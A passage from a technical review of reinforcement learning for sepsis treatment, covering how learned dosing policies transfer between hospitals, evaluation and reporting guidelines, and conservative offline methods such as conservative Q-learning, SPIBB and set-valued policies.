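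Learned policies are dangerous for a new patient who resembles nobody in the training data, because a system like the AI Clinician will still recommend a dose for her. Nguyen and colleagues warn that models trained in specialist academic centres may perform differently in community hospitals. That concern applies to the AI Clinician and to the policy in *Deep reinforcement learning extracts the optimal sepsis treatment policy from treatment records*, which Choi, Oh and colleagues trained on 16,744 admissions to such centres.

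The same recorded state can describe different kinds of patients at hospitals with different treatment practices. In the OVISS data, California clinicians typically added vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.14 µg/kg/min, while those at UPMC waited until 0.60. A patient on 0.40 without vasopressin would therefore be ordinary at UPMC but unusual in California, where her doctors might have had an unrecorded reason to avoid the drug. If so, a policy trained in California would have learned from patients who differed from UPMC's despite having the same readings. This problem is hard to spot because nothing in the new hospital's data looks wrong.

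Recording habits can make similar patients look different. In OVISS, 57 percent of UPMC patients were on a ventilator when shock began, compared with 1 percent in MIMIC-IV, where the figure was 9 percent over the whole period studied. Yet about 55 percent of the AI Clinician's MIMIC-III patients, from the same Boston hospital, had been on a ventilator, and many of them weren't in shock. The gap is too large to be mainly a difference between patients, and more likely reflects how the researchers extracted the data or how the hospitals stored them. Ventilation is one of the policy's inputs, so this difference in the data could by itself change the policy's advice. Staff can find such errors before a policy goes into use by comparing its inputs with patients' charts.

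Some variables are missing only because they arrive late. Laboratory results can take hours, so a system that needs them can't give immediate advice, as Drudi, Mollura and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*. They rebuilt the AI Clinician's method with 20,496 MIMIC-III stays and different sets of variables, training each version 250 times. The best score was 90.4 with all 48 variables, 91.1 without laboratory results, and 97.3 with just six variables, mostly measures of heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen. These scores can't show that hospitals with less data could safely use a policy without blood tests, because never giving any drugs scored 92.9, more than the full model.

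### Patients who were rare in training

None of these transfer studies reports how its policy performed for patients who were rare in the training data. Kalimouttou and colleagues came closest by comparing results by sex, by race, and between patients under and over 65, and they found no significant differences. They also warn that the policy may transfer poorly to groups with few patients in the training data.

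Patients from a small demographic group don't necessarily have rare clinical states. The OVISS training data included 342 Black patients, but one with typical readings could have many close matches among the other 3,607 people. A 60-year-old white man with liver failure and an unusual combination of readings might have none. A comparison by race or an average over thousands of outside patients would not reveal bad recommendations for him.

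A more direct test would count the training examples that support the recommended dose for each outside patient, then report results separately for low and high counts. This would be simple for the AI Clinician, because its method already produces those counts. The eRI group has nearly six times as many admissions as the training set, so if practice were similar, a dose with six examples in training would appear about 35 times in eRI. About three of those 35 patients would die if the true survival rate on that dose were 92 percent, and ten or eleven would die if it were 70 percent. Six patients are too few to reliably tell those two rates apart, but 35 would usually be enough, provided that doctors hadn't chosen the dose for reasons missing from the record.

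## Guidelines for evaluating learned treatment policies

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* is a three-page comment published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2019, a few months after the AI Clinician appeared in the same journal. It offers three questions for people who read studies of such systems, while the 2018 preprint by Gottesman and colleagues has rules for people who run them. All seven people who wrote the comment had also worked on the preprint, and three of them, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, were among the AI Clinician's developers.

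### Three questions for readers

Readers should ask whether the system had all the information that influenced doctors' decisions. Neither a doctor nor an algorithm can dose vasopressors well without information about the patient's heart disease or the last 24 hours of treatment. If such information is missing, the results may be confounded. A good study lists its variables, identifies the clinicians who reviewed them, and names important variables missing from the records, such as frailty.

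The next question, "How big was that big data, really?", concerns the effective sample size, which was only a few dozen in Gottesman's sepsis test. A study should report this number beside every estimated value.

The final question is whether the policy will behave as intended with future patients. Even with complete data and a perfect evaluation, it could optimize the wrong goal, such as blood pressure alone, or become outdated as treatment standards change. Gottesman and colleagues found a related problem in a policy that could only choose when to put patients on a ventilator. It recommended ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did, because that was the only treatment available to it. The excess disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors to its options. Riachi and colleagues warn that a policy that also orders blood tests might learn to skip them if a bad result would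 lower its reward.

For one part of reward design there is an exact check. Extra rewards during a stay don't change which policy is best if each has the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any score of the patient's state that equals zero once the stay has ended. Added up over a stay with discounting, these terms cancel until only the score of the starting state remains, and no dose can change that. Riachi and colleagues point out that the rewards for SOFA score and lactate in Raghu's 2017 systems don't have this form. They can therefore change which doses come out best, even if survival is the real goal. A study with such rewards should at least report whether its recommendations change without them.

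### Rules for researchers

The preprint's rules are general, so the right-hand column below lists what a study would have to publish to show that it followed them.

| Rule | What a compliant study would report |
|---|---|
| Collect the information that guides current practice, and keep it when simplifying the data | Which clinicians reviewed the variables and states, and what they found missing |
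| Keep to actions that doctors took often enough to evaluate | How many similar patients received each recommended dose, and how many recommendations fall below a stated minimum |
| Stay close to clinicians' practice | How often policy and doctors agree, both at single steps and over whole stays |
| Inspect the importance weights | The effective sample size, the largest weights, and the severity and length of stay of the patients who carry them |
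| Have experts examine the policy, especially where it departs from practice | Which measurements predict disagreement, which cases the experts reviewed, and what the researchers changed as a result |

The AI Clinician's developers partly followed the second rule by excluding very rare actions and reporting how often doctors had chosen the recommended ones. They didn't publish the weights, which would have helped settle their dispute with Jeter's group.

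Gottesman and colleagues want experts involved at every stage. Clinicians can check whether each state represents a recognisable group of patients and whether the reward matches what doctors are trying to achieve. They can also vary one measurement and see whether the recommended dose changes as expected, as Ren and Liao later did with lactate.

Some checks need no expert. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* tests its estimate of the clinicians' policy by calculating the mortality that this policy would produce in patients held back from training and comparing it with their actual mortality. A large difference would mean either that doctors' behaviour had changed between the training patients and the held-back patients or that the states left out something doctors were responding to.

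### Choosing which charts to read

Nobody can review 20,000 hospital stays by hand, so experts need a way to choose which cases to review. Ji and colleagues use *trajectory inspection*, which selects patients for whom the policy recommends surprisingly aggressive treatment or the model predicts a surprisingly good outcome. They found the woman recovering from heart bypass surgery by looking for surprisingly aggressive treatment.

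To find the second group, the researchers started from each recorded patient's first state and simulated five stays under the learned policy. They compared the average simulated reward with the actual reward and looked for the starting states with the largest gap. Clinical notes helped them judge whether the predicted improvement was believable.

One of the patients reviewed was a man who had collapsed and turned out to have advanced lung cancer. All five simulations ended with him alive at 90 days, and two ended after just four hours. In reality, he, his family and his doctors agreed to stop aggressive treatment 12 days after the recorded period, and he died soon afterwards. Different doses of fluid and vasopressor would have been very unlikely to save him, because they wouldn't have treated the tumour.

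The early endings led Ji and colleagues to a flaw in how the data represent time. A record stops after 20 steps even if the patient is still in intensive care, and the code then adds an artificial move to "survived" or "died". Suppose a state appears 100 times, ten of them at the 20th step, where the record ends. The model then learns that a patient in this state has at least a 10 percent chance of finishing her stay within four hours, even on her first day. The developers' simulation had matched the average length of stay, but an average can match even when the distribution is wrong. In the replication, the recorded lengths formed a hump, while the simulated lengths were most often short, with longer stays steadily less common.

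The team also noticed simulated patients going home while on vasopressors, which doctors would normally reduce and stop before discharge. Among recorded stays that ended in discharge and survival, 4.9 percent had a vasopressor dose in the last step, compared with 52.8 percent in simulations under the learned policy. This is partly because each four-hour step records only the highest dose, so a patient who came off the drug early in the last step looks the same as one still receiving it at the end.

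Two charts can't show how often a policy is wrong, especially when researchers choose them for being extreme. They were useful here because each led the team to a question they could check across the whole dataset. The method also requires a model that can simulate patients. The AI Clinician has one, but a deep Q-network only estimates values, so researchers would have to build a separate simulator for it.

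### Comparing with policies that should lose

A simpler test is to also score obviously bad policies. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues compared ten policies on MIMIC-III sepsis data. Four came from reinforcement learning and one from supervised learning, which imitates doctors. The other five were naive rules, such as giving random doses, no drugs, or the maximum dose of both drugs. They ran 17,550 evaluations to cover every combination of the ten policies, nine measures, 13 patient groups, three rewards and five random starts.

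The table gives some results for a reward based on NEWS2, an early-warning score calculated from vital signs. Patients lose points at each step for being unwell and another point for dying, so scores closer to zero are better. The doctors' actual score was −4.39.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Always the maximum dose | −4.62 | −0.19 |
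| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |

Random dosing beat the doctors on both measures. The doubly robust results are even less believable, because all ten policies scored far better than the doctors. Giving everyone the maximum dose would supposedly have removed about 96 percent of the penalty. The imitation policy copies doctors, so it should score about as well as they do. It roughly did under importance sampling, but not under the doubly robust estimator. The researchers attribute this to errors in both parts of that estimator, the value model and the estimated probabilities of doctors' choices.

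The winner also depended on the reward. The deep Q-network won most often when the reward was based on NEWS2, and conservative Q-learning won most often when it was based only on survival. With a reward based on SOFA scores, imitation won more often than any of the reinforcement learning policies.

*Position* recommends reporting results for naive policies, policies that imitate doctors, and separate groups of patients. If random dosing scores higher than doctors, the most likely explanation is that the evaluation doesn't work, in which case a learned policy's high score on it is weak evidence that the policy is good.

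The researchers are more hopeful about particular groups. Among patients whose NEWS2 score fell quickly but unevenly, conservative Q-learning scored −1.90 under weighted importance sampling, against −3.01 for imitation and −3.41 for doctors. But random dosing also beat the doctors in this group, scoring −3.14. Because the group depends on how patients' NEWS2 scores changed during the stay, a doctor couldn't identify its members when choosing a dose. Groups based on patients' condition at the start of the stay, which the researchers suggest for future work, would be more useful.

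### Reporting standards and who follows them

Several formal standards now cover medical AI, but they fit retrospective studies of dosing policies poorly.

| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Studies that develop or test prediction models |
| DECIDE-AI | Early use of a decision-support system in live care |
| SPIRIT-AI | Protocols for trials of AI systems |
| CONSORT-AI | Reports of those trials |

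The EQUATOR Network's *TRIPOD + AI statement* defines the first of these guidelines, and *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* describes the other three. DECIDE-AI is the most relevant to a dosing policy that is about to reach doctors. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 151 experts helped develop it, and it focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. Its checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers have to say, for example, who will use the system and where it fits into patients' care. However, a study that uses only old records can't report on live use, as DECIDE-AI requires, and TRIPOD + AI is meant for prediction models, which a dosing policy isn't.

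Individual researchers have proposed standards to fill this gap. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, from September 2026, sets out six stages, from defining the problem to monitoring the system after launch. For retrospective estimates, it calls for several estimators, effective sample sizes, uncertainty intervals and simple clinical baselines. It also treats testing changes to the reward as a main analysis. If a small change produces a very different policy, the researchers have found a problem with their goal rather than a better treatment. The paper recommends making clinical prohibitions absolute, because other rewards can outweigh even a large penalty.

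*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) offers a six-step checklist based on a study of drugs that prevent clots after a stroke. The steps cover fitted Q-evaluation, support in the data, hidden confounders, confounding within the reward, comparison with simpler causal methods, and consistency across patient groups. Although the study had 44,894 patients and only two decisions per patient, the effective sample size for importance sampling was 0.21 percent of the total, or about 94 people.

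The step about rewards came from Rhee's stroke study, where fitted Q-evaluation first gave the learned policy a small advantage over doctors (p = 0.0002). The reward reflected patients' disability three months later, which depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. When Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's condition at admission, the advantage shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.29). In theory, this subtraction should lower both policies' values equally, since both start with the same patients, so the change suggests that the first evaluation hadn't fully accounted for severity. However, the new reward also left out extra points for death and good recovery, which could explain some of the change.

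Rhee notes that three highly cited papers, including the AI Clinician paper, don't report the checklist's first step, fitted Q-evaluation. It is harsh to judge a 2018 paper by this step, because the studies favouring that method came later. The checklist comes from one registry, and no one has validated it elsewhere.

A broader count by Smit, Krijthe, Komorowski and colleagues (2023), in *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, found 26 reinforcement learning studies that used real intensive-care data. Only 14 used importance sampling, a model-based estimate, a doubly robust estimate or some combination of these. Thirteen used the U-shaped plot of mortality against dose difference, and nine of those used no other evaluation. Two reported no evaluation. Smit and colleagues advise against the plot, as Gottesman and colleagues did in 2018.

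The review also checked whether studies mentioned the three assumptions needed to draw causal conclusions from records: the data include all confounders, every kind of patient had some chance of each treatment, and a treatment has the same effect however doctors came to choose it. Only seven of the 79 studies, some of which used statistical methods other than reinforcement learning, mentioned all three. Reinforcement learning studies omitted them more often than the rest.

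The review covers work up to March 2023, and its totals combine studies from before and after the 2019 guidelines. They show that many published studies fell short of the guidelines, but not whether the guidelines changed anything.

### Does staying close to practice rule out discovery?

The rule about staying close to clinicians' practice means that a learned policy can't improve on that practice much. For example, suppose 3,855 patients each stay for 13 steps, and at every step doctors choose equally often between doses A and B. Current survival is about 80 percent. Always giving A would raise it by ten percentage points, and smaller shifts towards A would bring proportionally smaller gains.

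Each step divides the expected effective sample size by Σ π₁(a)² / π₀(a), where π₁ is the new policy and π₀ the clinicians' policy. For a policy that gives A 60 percent of the time, this is 0.6²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5, or 1.04. Over 13 steps, these factors multiply to about 1.67, which leaves an effective sample size of 2,315 patients.

| How often the policy gives A | Effective sample size | True gain in survival | Approximate 95 percent margin of error |
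|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2,315 | 2 points | ±1.6 points |
| 70% | 560 | 4 points | ±3.3 points |
| 80% | 71 | 6 points | ±9 points |
| 100% | less than 1 | 10 points | No usable estimate |

The records are sufficient to evaluate only the two modest shifts, not the best policy. Staying close to doctors' practice therefore has to mean adjusting how often each dose is used. Always choosing doctors' most common dose departs too far from their practice, since it left only 167 patients in Gottesman's data whose treatment matched the policy.

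Modest shifts could still add up. If doctors adopted the 60 percent policy and survival improved, their new records would contain more examples of A and could support a further shift. This would be slow and wouldn't work well for rare treatments. If doctors gave A only 2 percent of the time, a policy could double its use and keep about three quarters of the effective sample, but the gain in survival would be about 0.2 points, too small to detect.

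The 2019 comment accepts this limit and concludes that learning from records will be most reliable for "refining existing practices". Gottesman and colleagues write more bluntly that "AI is not magic" and can't find a superb treatment that no doctor ever tried. They think a realistic goal is to work out which of doctors' existing choices were best. Two months after signing the comment, Komorowski argued in his reply to Jeter that an algorithm might find new or infrequent treatment patterns.

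Both positions can be right if researchers make different claims for different policies. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* treats retrospective studies as a way to find promising treatments before anyone tries them on patients, and a policy's distance from past practice as a sign of how much remains untested. On that view, researchers could publish a sharply different policy as a proposal for a trial, as Kalimouttou and colleagues did with early vasopressin. But the records would have to include some patients who received the recommended treatment.

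## Whether conservative training makes recommendations cautious

Researchers can also try to make a policy cautious during training, by lowering the estimated value of doses that the records cover poorly. The usual name for this is *pessimism*. Algorithms that can experiment tend to do the opposite. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, they raise the value of uncertain actions, try them, and learn from the results. An offline algorithm never gets those results, so a pessimistic one subtracts a penalty in the Bellman equation:

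Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s, a, s′) × V(s′) − b(s, a)

The penalty b(s, a) is larger where the estimate is less certain. Some methods rule out doubtful doses altogether instead of penalising them.

### Ways of lowering an estimate

In the earlier example of 40 patients in one state, 35 received high doses and five received no treatment. With a return of +100 for survival and −100 for death, the average was −20 with high doses and +20 without treatment, so an ordinary policy recommends no treatment. A pessimistic policy can compare worst cases. The upper 95 percent limits on mortality are about 76 percent with high doses and 85 percent without treatment. The worst-case returns are therefore about −52 and −71, and the pessimistic policy recommends high doses.

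Conservative training favors the high dose because there are more records of high doses. It would make the same choice even if 60 percent of untreated patients really did survive. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that this principle can guarantee a policy that does about as well as any other policy the data cover well.

A count threshold, such as the AI Clinician's five-count rule, is cruder. A threshold of ten would rule out leaving the 40 patients untreated.

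*Batch-constrained Q-learning*, from *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), restricts the policy to actions that clinicians were reasonably likely to choose. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, adapted it to a fixed list of actions. An action is allowed only if

π₀(a|s) / max π₀(a′|s) > τ

where π₀ is the estimated clinicians' policy and the maximum is the probability of their most common choice. With τ at 0 this is ordinary Q-learning, and with τ at 1 it is imitation. For the 40 patients, the ratio for no treatment is 5/35, or 0.14, so a τ of 0.2 excludes it.

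*Conservative Q-learning* changes the values themselves. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to minimise

α × [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Σ π₀(a|s) × Q(s, a)] + ½ × (prediction error)²

averaged over the records. The first term in the brackets is close to the highest value in the state, so training pushes that value down. The second pushes up the values of the doses that doctors gave. Without this second push, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes, the estimates tend to end up far too low. The number α sets the strength of both.

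If the values are in a table, the penalty on each action can be written out:

α × [μ(a|s) / π₀(a|s) − 1]

Here μ(a|s) is exp Q(s, a) divided by its sum over all actions, so it is near 1 for an action that clearly ranks highest. For the 40 patients, high doses rank above no treatment once α exceeds about 12. But the formula contains only the *share* of patients who received each dose. With 3,500 treated and 500 untreated patients and the same survival rates, the ranking would change at the same α, although the evidence for leaving patients untreated would then be strong. Kumar and colleagues prove that their method gives a lower bound on the policy's average value if α is large enough, and how large it must be depends on the state with the fewest records. In practice researchers use a single α for all states.

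Another approach goes back to what clinicians did wherever the counts are low. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, call it SPIBB. If a dose has fewer than N examples in a state, the new policy gives it exactly as often as clinicians did:

π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) when the count of (s, a) is below N

The remaining probability goes to whichever well-recorded dose has the highest value. With N at 10, the policy leaves 12.5 percent of the 40 patients untreated, as doctors did, and gives the rest high doses. If 20 of the 35 treated patients had received moderate doses and 15 had received high doses, the policy would give 87.5 percent of patients whichever dose had done better.

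SPIBB comes with a proof that, with high probability, its policy does at most slightly worse than clinicians, but the proof is of little practical use for sepsis. With 750 states, 25 actions, a discount of 0.99 and an allowed loss of ten points on the ±100 scale, it requires billions of examples of every state-action combination that the policy is free to change. Researchers therefore choose N by experiment.

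The last approach uses an *ensemble*, a group of models that differ in their training data or random starting points. Disagreement between them serves as a measure of uncertainty. Fujimoto and colleagues describe algorithms that use the lowest estimate in the group, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* trains 25 networks on resampled sepsis records and ranks nine possible actions by

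β × (scaled value) + (1 − β) × (probability that clinicians would choose it) − λ × (disagreement)

The user sets β and λ, and so decides how much to trust the networks and how much to trust past practice.

### What happened with sepsis records

Kaushik, Kummetha and colleagues (2022) added the conservative penalty to one of Raghu's deep Q-networks in *A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies*. They wanted to fix the network's doses for patients with SOFA scores above 15, which had differed from the doctors'. With the penalty, the policy resembled the doctors' at every level of severity, so it recommended high doses of vasopressors for the sickest group. The only evidence that this would help patients was the U-shaped plot of mortality against dose difference, which random policies also produce. The researchers say their system still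 needs off-policy evaluation.

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, measured the effect of pessimism in more detail. They used 20,954 MIMIC-III patients with the AI Clinician's 750 states and 25 actions. Alongside the usual ±100 for survival or death, they kept a second score that loses 10 points whenever a patient receives a dose seen fewer than ten times in that state. Their method uses a softer form of SPIBB, from *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), which limits the total departure from clinicians' practice and counts departures more heavily where data are scarce. It also requires the new policy to do at least as well as clinicians on both scores. These are some of their doubly robust estimates:

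| Policy | Survival score | Points lost to rare treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Trained for survival only | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| The same, with SPIBB | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Trained for survival and against rare treatments | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| The same, with SPIBB | 86.8 | 2.5 |

Ignoring discounting, clinicians gave about 1.4 rare treatments per stay. The policy trained only for survival would give about 2.8 per stay, and the policies in the last two rows would give about one every four stays. The 10-point penalty accounts for nearly all of this reduction, since adding SPIBB to it made almost no difference. Without the penalty, SPIBB kept the policy very close to clinicians' practice.

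Conservative training did not make the evaluation any less optimistic, and the survival scores aren't believable. A survivor of an average stay contributes only about 88 points, so a score of 97.7 is impossible unless stays become much shorter. Even a score of 86.8 would mean that fewer than 1 percent of patients die.

In 722 of the 750 states, the doctors' most common choice included no vasopressor. The policy trained only for survival recommended one in 562 of those 722 states. The cautious policy in the table's last row did so in 93, which is much closer to common practice. But when the cautious policy did recommend a vasopressor, it chose a dose in the upper half of the range about half the time (47 of 93), as the survival policy did (295 of 562).

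Satija and colleagues also removed every combination with fewer than 100 examples from the training data. An ordinary policy trained on the remaining data scored 11.3 for survival, compared with 66.0 for clinicians. They suggest that some rare treatments may be essential to a good policy. Another possibility is that deleting so many steps distorted the record of how patients change.

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) addresses a different weakness: conservative Q-learning discourages unusual doses, but a series of ordinary doses can still take a patient into a condition that the records hardly cover. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the method can leave high values on poorly covered combinations of state and dose. Yan's group trained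 a "guardian", a classifier that draws a boundary around most of the recorded combinations. The policy must keep its expected visits outside the boundary below a limit and respect limits on low blood oxygen and low urine output.

They tested this on 18,923 MIMIC-III stays, rewarding low SOFA scores. Adding the guardian to conservative Q-learning raised agreement with clinicians from 79 to 91 percent, but it also raised estimated mortality from 4.9 to 5.5 percent. Their main policy, which learns from a model of how patients change, agreed with clinicians 55 percent of the time with the guardian and almost never without it.

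Yan and colleagues report an estimated mortality of 1.4 percent for the main policy, against 6.3 percent for standard care, a reduction of 78 percent. This reduction is about as hard to believe as the AI Clinician's score. The figure for standard care also looks low, since 11.3 percent of the AI Clinician's MIMIC-III patients died in hospital.

In February 2026, *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* introduced geometric pessimism, a method that measures how far each recorded combination of state and dose lies from its ten nearest neighbours in the data. The 30 percent of records closest to their neighbours carry no penalty, and the others lose more reward the more isolated they are. The method adds this penalty to implicit Q-learning, which learns only from doses that doctors gave.

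| Measure on MIMIC-III | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with clinicians | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Agreement in the last steps of a stay | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| Average deviation in vasopressor dose | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Entropy of the policy | 0.83 | 0.69 |

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over the possible doses. A value of 0.83 corresponds to an even choice among about 2.3 doses, and 0.69 to an even choice between two. The pessimistic policy was thus more definite in its recommendations, and overall it was slightly further from what doctors did. The paper presents the lower entropy as an advantage. It may be useful in a robot, but a doctor treating an unusual patient would benefit from the extra confidence only if it was justified. The differences are also small, and the sepsis results have no error margins.

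### Rare doses and rare patients

Most of these experiments support the claim that pessimism discourages rare doses. Rare patients are harder to handle because the records may contain too little about *any* dose for someone in their condition.

Suppose a state has only six recorded patients. Three received high doses, and two of them survived. Two received fluid alone, and one survived. The last received nothing and survived. The table compares the methods in this state and in the state with 40 patients, with τ at 0.2, α at 15 and a minimum count of 10. The number of records behind each recommendation is in brackets.

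| Method | State with 40 patients | State with six patients |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average return | No treatment (5) | No treatment (1) |
| Count threshold | High doses (35) | No dose permitted |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | High doses (35) | No treatment (1) |
| Conservative Q-learning | High doses (35) | No treatment (1) |
| SPIBB | High doses 87.5%, none 12.5% | High doses 50%, fluid 33%, none 17% |
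| Lower confidence limit | High doses (35) | High doses (3) |

Batch-constrained and conservative Q-learning both reject a treatment given to five of the 40 patients in the larger state but accept one given to one of the six patients in the smaller state, because they depend on the share of patients who received a treatment, not the number. These calculations assume a table of values. A neural network also draws on patients in similar states, which improves its estimates if those patients respond to treatment in the same way but can mislead it otherwise.

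Choosing the treatment with the highest lower confidence limit takes the counts into account, but it still always produces a recommendation. The 95 percent interval for survival on high doses runs from 9 to 99 percent. The lower limits for no treatment and for fluid alone are about 3 and 1 percent, so the method recommends high doses. A doctor would see the same kind of recommendation as for a state with thousands of patients.

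Conservative training does not necessarily make recommendations cautious, because a policy chooses a dose by comparing the doses available within a state. If a penalty for uncertainty lowers every dose's value by 50 points, the dose that ranked first still ranks first. The penalty does affect earlier decisions, because it lowers the value of the rare state and so favours doses that keep patients out of it, but this doesn't help a patient who is already in that state when she arrives.

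The guardian has a similar gap. It limits how often patients end up outside the well-covered region, but only on average. The average would be about the same whether 2 percent of patients spent their whole stay outside and the rest stayed inside, or every patient spent 2 percent of the time outside. The boundary is also meant to exclude a small fraction of the recorded combinations, which are likely to include those of the most unusual patients.

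Pei and colleagues limit how far recommendations depart from clinical practice in a different way. Because their system chooses among eight proposals from a model that imitates doctors, it can make a dose at most eight times as likely as that model does. But the model gives probabilities for all 25 doses even for a patient unlike any in its training data, so the system always recommends a dose.

SPIBB and the count threshold come closest to solving the problem, because they at least identify the combinations with too few records. For those combinations, SPIBB copies the doctors' policy, which is sensible if that policy is known, but for the six patients the only evidence of it is six decisions. The count threshold leaves no permitted dose, so the recommendation depends on the default the programmer chose. In Ji and colleagues' replication of the AI Clinician, the default was no treatment.

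### Imitation, mild doses and warnings

Pessimistic training mainly makes a policy follow ordinary practice. The word "conservative" can also suggest that a policy recommends gentle treatment or warns doctors when it has little evidence, but the training does less to produce either behavior.

Ordinary practice can be aggressive. Kaushik's conservative policy recommended high vasopressor doses for the sickest patients because their doctors gave them. These recommendations were probably better than the original network's, since a low dose can be more dangerous than a high one for a patient in severe shock. A rule that always preferred the smaller dose would repeat the undertreatment that Gottesman and Jeter found.

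Warning a doctor that a recommendation is uncertain requires an output separate from the ranking of doses. Disagreement among the 25 networks in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* provides one. In an example patient who died, and in others like him, the networks disagreed more as the patient's condition worsened. The researchers attribute this partly to how uncommon such states are in the training data.

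Liu and colleagues also report uncertainty separately, using their 100 resampled versions of the MIMIC-III data. Their system recommends the dose with the highest value and labels the others as accepted, rejected or unobserved. It rejects a dose whose value is lower than the recommended dose's with 99 percent confidence. Doctors chose a rejected dose 69.9 percent of the time.

That figure probably reflects the test more than the doctors. The test treats the results from the 100 resampled datasets as if they were independent observations. For the 40 patients, the gap of 40 points between no treatment and high doses has a standard error of about 47, so it could easily be due to chance. Yet in 100 resampled datasets, no treatment would come out ahead often enough for the test to reject high doses with far more than 99 percent confidence. Running more resamples would increase that confidence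 without adding any patients. A warning system built this way would often give no warning when doctors most needed one.

### Hidden confounding remains

All these methods address shortages of data, so hidden confounding can still distort their recommendations. In the earlier example of 100 patients, unrecorded severity made a helpful vasopressor look harmful. Giving the drug and withholding it were both common enough that a limit on unusual doses would not have ruled out either. Ranking the options by their lower confidence limits would also favour withholding the drug.

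Liu and colleagues found a related bias in their own algorithm, which learned to undertreat everyone in states that mixed very sick patients with healthier ones. They reduced the bias by grouping patients according to the measurements most closely related to treatment and outcome, but this method can only use recorded measurements.

Imitation gives some protection by keeping the policy from acting on the false comparison, but it can't reproduce decisions that doctors based on unrecorded information. In the 100-patient example, doctors gave the drug mostly to the severely ill, and 41 patients died. A policy that copied their rate of treatment without information about severity would give the drug to half of each group, and on average 42.5 patients would die. SPIBB's guarantee of doing about as well as clinicians doesn't cover this loss, because it assumes that the clinicians' choices depended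 only on the recorded state.

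## Policies that offer several doses or decline to choose

Conservative training can change which dose ranks first, but the policy still recommends a single dose for each patient. A system can instead list several acceptable doses, warn against dangerous ones, or leave the decision to a clinician. All three designs depend on estimated values, which are least reliable for rare patients.

### Every dose within a margin of the best

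A *set-valued policy* maps each state to one or more actions. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) developed one for sepsis in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They reasoned that when the reward is survival alone, many doses have nearly equal values but differ in side effects, cost or how the patient feels about them. A doctor can weigh those differences and choose from the set.

The user sets a margin ζ (zeta) between 0 and 1. If V*(s) is the value of a state under the best possible treatment, the policy must satisfy

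V(s) ≥ (1 − ζ) × V*(s)

in every state. The margin is a percentage because a fixed loss that hardly matters to a healthy patient could be devastating to a sick one. V(s) is a worst-case value, which assumes that the doctor picks the lowest-valued dose on the list now and at every later step:

V(s) = min Q(s, a), over the doses *a* on the list

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s, a, s′) × V(s′)

A dose gets onto the list if its Q(s, a) is at least (1 − ζ) × V*(s).

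Suppose a patient has one treatment decision left, and each dose's value is the chance of survival. If the best dose has a value of 0.80, the threshold for offering a dose is 0.76 with a 5 percent margin and 0.72 with a 10 percent margin.

| Dose | Value | On the list at 5% | On the list at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 mL of fluid, low vasopressor | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| 250 mL of fluid, no vasopressor | 0.78 | Yes | Yes |
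| One litre of fluid, low vasopressor | 0.75 | No | Yes |
| Nothing | 0.60 | No | No |

The worst-case value of this state is therefore 0.78 with the narrow margin and 0.75 with the wide one.

One step earlier, the best dose is worth 0.85 and another dose always leads to the state in the table. With a 10 percent margin, a dose must be worth at least 0.765 to be included. The second dose would be worth 0.80 if the doctor chose perfectly afterwards, but its worst-case value is 0.75, so the rule excludes it. If the rule didn't use worst-case values, small losses could accumulate. A doctor who lost 5 percent at each of 13 steps would keep only 0.95¹³, or 51 percent, of the best value.

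Tang and colleagues first estimate V* with ordinary Q-learning. They then replay recorded stays. At each step, the algorithm uses its current estimates to draw up the list for the patient's next state. It then moves the value of the recorded dose towards the reward plus the discounted value of the worst dose on that list. If no dose qualifies, it uses the value of the best dose instead.

Tang and colleagues prove that this process settles on a unique answer if rewards are never negative and no state can recur. Sepsis patients do return to earlier states, and then there may be no consistent list. In one of the paper's examples, an action leads back to the previous state, which reduces the value only slightly if it happens once. But with that action on the list, the worst case is a doctor who chooses it forever, so its value falls below the threshold and it has to be removed. Once it is removed,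 its value rises above the threshold again. Tang and colleagues suggest making the time step part of the state, which would prevent such loops but leave far fewer records for each state.

### The lists for sepsis patients

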